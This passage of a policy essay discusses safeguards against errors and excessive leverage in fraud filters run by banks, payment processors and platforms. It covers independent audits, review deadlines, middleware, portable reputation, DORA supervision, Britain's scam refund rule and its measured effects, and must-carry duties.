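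The industry is moving towards consolidation. FICO's *The Future of Fraud Protection* urges banks to replace separate tools for card fraud, account fraud and scams with one platform, because criminals exploit the gaps between tools. FICO sells such a platform, but closing those gaps is a real advantage. A bank that follows this advice should still keep an independent way to review refused customers' cases, even if it is only a small team with access to other data.

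### Audits and deadlines

An independent auditor can measure a filter's errors on a *held-out sample*, a set of items with known answers that the provider has never seen. Most of the work is labelling. At one minute per item, a sample of 20,000 takes 333 hours to label, or about two months of one person's work. The auditor also has to discard each sample after use, because a provider that knew the items could adjust its filter to them.

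Publishing audit results may not change much. Since October 2023 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has published how much money large banks' customers lose to scams and how much they get back. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, banks used the figures mainly to compare themselves with each other. The figures were not a main reason for investing in fraud controls and probably had little influence on customers' choice of bank. Failing an audit should therefore have consequences. For example, a provider that exceeds the permitted rate of wrongful blocks could have to pay for a human review of every block until it passes.

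Influence operations lack the reliable labels that such an audit needs, so access for outside researchers is the best substitute. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the Digital Services Act have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms. This access creates a risk to users' privacy, and journalists who aren't attached to a research organisation generally don't qualify for it.

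Deadlines for reviewing blocks help individual users. In the Council of the EU's text, a bank that blocks a card must tell the customer why and check within two business days whether the reasons still apply. The bank need not give a reason where another law, such as the rules on money laundering, forbids it. A customer who wants the card unblocked must be able to reach a person free of charge, at least during business hours.

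Firms can decide large numbers of cases quickly. British customers made about 438,300 claims over bank-transfer scams in 18 months, and firms settled 82% of claims within five business days (PSR, 2026). These were refund requests, not complaints about blocks, but each also required a judgement.

A deadline can also produce careless reviews. Suppose a bank blocks 2,000 cards a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. The bank needs about 42 reviewers working eight hours each. With only 25 reviewers, it can still meet the deadline by spending six minutes on each case, and the easiest way to save time is to uphold the filter's decision. The auditor can detect this by planting known mistakes among the cases and counting how many the reviewers correct.

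### Giving users somewhere else to go

Neither audits nor reviews reduce a provider's leverage, which falls only when the customer has somewhere else to go.

*Middleware* is one way to provide this on social media. It is filtering software that works on top of a platform and that each user chooses from independent suppliers. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed it in 2020 as a way to weaken the largest platforms without breaking them up. The social network Bluesky has offered a version since March 2024. Anyone can run a service that labels posts and accounts, and subscribers decide whether to hide the labelled items, see a warning or ignore the label. One service labels screenshots from other social networks.

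Bluesky has shown that the idea is technically workable, but its labelling services reduce only part of its power. Everyone who uses its app also gets Bluesky's own moderation, and the company can remove an account from its servers whatever the labellers think. The labellers also see much less than Bluesky does. They can read public posts, but not login records like those that let Meta connect the gift-card accounts. Giving them such records would help them find influence operations but reduce users' privacy. Many labellers are volunteers who may stop at any time. If most users subscribed to the same labeller, it would gain some of the power that Bluesky had given up.

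Letting people choose their own filter is safest when its mistakes also harm the person choosing. Someone who picks a lax filter for their own feed sees more junk. A dishonest shop that could pick the filter for its own payments would choose the laxest one, and its customers would bear the losses.

A *portable reputation* lets honest users take their record with them when they change providers. Email already allows this to a limited extent, because filters rate a sender partly by the domain it authenticates. A shop can switch to another sending company and keep its domain's reputation, though not the reputation of its old network address. Payment processors could offer something similar by giving a departing shop a signed statement of its sales and disputes.

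Suppose a shop with annual card sales of $1 million wants to switch to a processor that knows nothing about it. As security, the new processor holds back 10% of the shop's sales for six months. It ends up holding $50,000, which costs the shop $5,000 a year if it borrows at 10%. If the processor drops this condition because of the shop's record, the shop can leave more easily, and the old processor loses some leverage. A portable record can also harm people, as Mastercard's register of terminated merchants shows, so the shop needs a right to correct it. Criminals may also buy a business for its clean record.

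Europe is trying to build alternatives to the card networks. Wero, a payment app that a group of European banks launched in 2024, moves money directly between bank accounts and is available in Germany, France and Belgium. In October 2026, *EU payment providers are building a new network* (Hale, 2026) reported that payment companies from several countries were setting up a common framework to reduce their reliance on American technology. The digital euro, electronic cash that the European Central Bank would issue, is further away. *Payments in 2027* (Ines, 2026) lists a pilot for the second half of 2027, and in October 2025 the central bank was aiming for a first issue in 2029 if lawmakers approved it.

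These projects reduce leverage only as far as customers use them. If 20% of a shop's customers could pay with Wero, losing card payments would still cost the shop up to 80% of its sales. The projects also need access to phones' contactless chips. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that the Payment Services Regulation will require phone makers to open these chips to payment apps on fair terms. Lídia Pereira, a Portuguese member of the European Parliament, argued for this rule so that Portugal's MB WAY could compete.

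A European payment network would not necessarily have helped the sanctioned judges in The Hague, because it would depend on European banks, and such banks also closed officials' accounts. The European alternatives rely largely on instant transfers, which are harder to reverse than card payments. Shoppers cheated by a fake shop can dispute a card payment, so a network built on transfers needs its own refund rules.

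### Supervising the suppliers

Public supervisors can inspect a supplier that no single bank is large enough to question. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave an important supplier. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, then inspect it, make recommendations and fine it if it won't cooperate. If it ignores their recommendations, national authorities can ultimately make banks stop using it.

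A rented fraud filter is a technology service, so DORA could cover its supplier. So far, supervisors have concentrated on the companies whose infrastructure the filters run on. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none known mainly for fraud filtering. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually extend to specialist AI companies.

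Britain has similar powers. Its rules on critical third parties took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury can designate any supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A year later it had not designated any, and a parliamentary committee urged it to move faster.

Both regimes mainly aim to keep services running. An inspector can ask whether a filter has a backup, but has no mandate to decide whether it refuses too many honest shops. Neither regime covers Gmail's spam filter for personal accounts or Meta's filters, because banks don't depend on them. Supervision can also increase concentration, because a bank may consider a designated supplier safer than an unsupervised rival.

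The supply chain makes it hard to decide which companies to designate. The Financial Stability Board notes that large technology companies increasingly offer both AI models and the computers that run them. A bank may rent its fraud filter from one company and its customer chatbot from another, yet both may run on the same supplier's model and cloud. Only a few of the authorities the Board surveyed ask firms how critical their AI applications are, so most could not detect this shared dependence from their own data.

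### Making companies pay for scams

Supervisors tell a company what to do, while liability rules change how much it loses if it does too little. Under existing EU rules, customers bear 86% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, according to *Win for consumers with new bank liability*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament.

Britain has gone furthest in shifting these losses. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund people who were tricked into sending money to a scammer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. A firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly careless.

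Frontier Economics found that in the first year scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Scams took £116 of every £1 million sent, down from £181. Victims got back 65% of all the money lost, up from 54%. The PSR's figure is 88% because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that liability helped is the pattern across firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut it by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to have a more normal one next. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much as the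 best, and chance can hardly explain so large a gap.

The gain is less certain after counting costs and side effects. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The net benefit would disappear if the rule caused 44% to 74% of that rise, depending on the cost estimate. Frontier thinks its estimate is more likely too low than too high, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. Including victims who take more than six months to report would also raise the estimated fall in losses to about £91 million, if the rule reduced those scams equally.

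Scammers also adapted within Britain, where the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly for small amounts. Some scammers seem to have asked victims for several small payments instead of one large one. Refunds also remain uneven, ranging from 21% to 94% of losses depending on the firm. The PSR planned to consult formally on the gaps in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

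### Do liable firms block too much?

A bank that has to refund scam victims has a reason to stop more transfers, and the formula for the cheapest threshold shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a customer wants to send £1,000. Wrongly stopping the transfer costs the bank £5 in staff time and goodwill, and the customer £20 in inconvenience. Letting a scam through costs the victim £1,000 before any refund, and the bank £2 in goodwill plus whatever it must refund.

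| Losses that count | Wrongly stopping | Missing a scam | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's, with no refund | £5 | £2 | 71% |
| The bank's, when it refunds half | £5 | £502 | 1.0% |
| The bank's and the customer's | £25 | £1,002 | 2.4% |

Without liability for scams, the bank lets almost every transfer through. With it, the bank blocks transfers with as little as a 1% chance of being scams, although it would be better overall to let through those below 2.4%. This happens because the bank ignores the £20 that a wrongful block costs the customer. If the bank had to pay £7.50 to each customer it wrongly blocked, it would block only transfers with at least a 2.4% chance of being scams. The remedy is therefore to keep the liability for scams and add a smaller one for wrongful blocks.

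There is little British evidence of excessive blocking. Frontier found extra checks mainly on risky payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers kept growing overall. This suggests that wrongful blocking was not widespread, but transfers could grow even if banks wrongly stopped one in every thousand. Some people in the industry told Frontier that firms might drop riskier customers, and a year may be too short to see that.

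Liability may also concentrate the market further. Twelve of the 23 firms that answered Frontier's question had used outside suppliers to combat scams since 2023. FICO argues that rules like Britain's mean banks need advanced fraud technology. The cost is hardest on small firms, and at one firm the increase in refunds alone came to 2.6% of revenue. If small firms all buy from the same few suppliers, the regulator will have reduced fraud but made them all dependent on those suppliers.

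### Europe and Australia choose narrower rules

The EU's refund rule covers fewer scams than Britain's. A bank must refund a consumer tricked by a scammer who posed as that bank and appeared to use its phone number or another of its channels. Someone who paid a scammer posing as a relative, a courier or the police gets no refund under this rule. The consumer must report the fraud to the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. The bank must prove any claim that the consumer was grossly negligent.

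The member states adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and according to The Portugal Brief, the final vote is on 14 December. The rules will apply 21 months after they come into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

The regulation also lets banks recover refunds from online platforms. René Repasi, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, called this a win (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The technology industry group CCIA Europe called the approach "dangerous and misguided" and predicted that it would help fraudsters exploit consumers (Finextra, *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*).

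The platform must pay only if it knew about the fraudulent content, or about facts that should have revealed it, and did not remove the content promptly. It has no general duty to look for scams. These rules give platforms a strong reason to act on notices from banks, and perhaps to remove honest advertisers whom a bank reports by mistake. They give platforms less reason to lower a threshold such as Meta's 95%. A court may have to decide whether a platform "knew" about an advertisement that its own filter had scored as 90% likely to be a scam. If so, keeping the threshold that high would become expensive, but platforms might also prefer filters that produce fewer scores that could be used as evidence against them.

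Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. They can face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they don't. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but can claim compensation from a company that failed in its duties. The framework covers the platforms where many scams begin, which Britain's refund rule does not. But a victim may find it hard to show which company failed. In late 2025 the government was still consulting on which firms to include, so the framework has produced no results to compare with Britain's.

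### A duty to carry every lawful user

Liability for wrongful blocks makes it more expensive to refuse honest people. A *must-carry* duty goes further and forbids a provider to refuse anyone acting lawfully. Europe will have a version of this duty for payments. A bank can't refuse a valid order unless it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, and under the Council of the EU's text a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual. Many filters work largely by spotting unusual behaviour, so banks will need other evidence to justify a refusal. To discourage banks from dropping risky customers, the text also obliges the recipient's bank to send money back only when the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible".

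A provider can't know for certain which applicants are lawful. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 applications for accounts, 10,000 of them from abusers. If it refuses applicants it considers at least 50% likely to be abusers, it turns away 9,000 abusers and 1,700 honest people. A must-carry law that raises this threshold to 95% would cut those refusals to 6,000 abusers and 200 honest people. The law would give accounts to 1,500 more honest people and 3,000 more abusers. It is worth having only if being refused harms an honest person more than twice as much as an abuser's account harms everyone else.

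That may well be true of a bank account, since people need one to receive wages and pay rent. EU law already gives legal residents a right to a basic account, though banks can refuse where money-laundering rules require it. Limits on the account can reduce the harm. If the 3,000 abusers could each steal $5,000 through a full account, they could take $15 million in total. A $200 limit would reduce that to $600,000, and most honest customers could raise their limits after a few months of normal use.

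The duty fits social media badly. Most posts in an influence operation are lawful, so a platform that had to carry every lawful post would have to leave the operation running. Lawmakers would need an exception for accounts that deceive people about who runs them, and platforms would still have to judge which accounts those are. American law is also an obstacle. Texas passed a law in 2021 that forbids the largest platforms to remove posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed are protected speech.

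A narrower duty would forbid providers from refusing customers as a matter of policy but still let them refuse customers based on a fraud score. This would have protected the lawful gun shops that American banks dropped, and it would admit few additional fraudsters. The duty needs an auditor who can run the hidden-category test, to stop providers from hiding a policy inside a fraud score. It also needs a decision about which services are essential enough to justify it, because it restricts a company's freedom to choose its customers.

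### Which safeguard to try first

| Risk | First safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update breaks the filter | Staged release, with the last good version ready to load | New protection arrives later |
| The filter for card payments is down | Fail open, except for goods that thieves can easily resell | Some extra fraud |
| The filter for bank transfers is down | Stop or delay transfers to new payees | Delays for honest customers |
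| Several filters refuse the same honest people | A second filter with separate data and a separate model | Some frauds get back in |
| Outsiders can't measure the errors | An independent audit on a held-out sample | Labelling the sample |
| A wrongly blocked user gets no answer | Human review by a deadline, tested with planted mistakes | Reviewers' wages |
| A provider has too much leverage | An alternative that customers already use, and a portable reputation | Years of investment, and payments that are harder to reverse |
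| Many banks depend on one supplier | Supervision under DORA or its British equivalent | Inspections, and an advantage for designated suppliers |
| A company tolerates scams because others bear the losses | Liability for scams, with a smaller payment for wrongful blocks | Compliance, which weighs most on small firms |
| A provider refuses lawful customers by policy | A narrow duty to carry them, with audits of the fraud score | Less freedom to choose customers |
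| A platform stops looking for influence operations | Data access for outside researchers | Risk to users' privacy |
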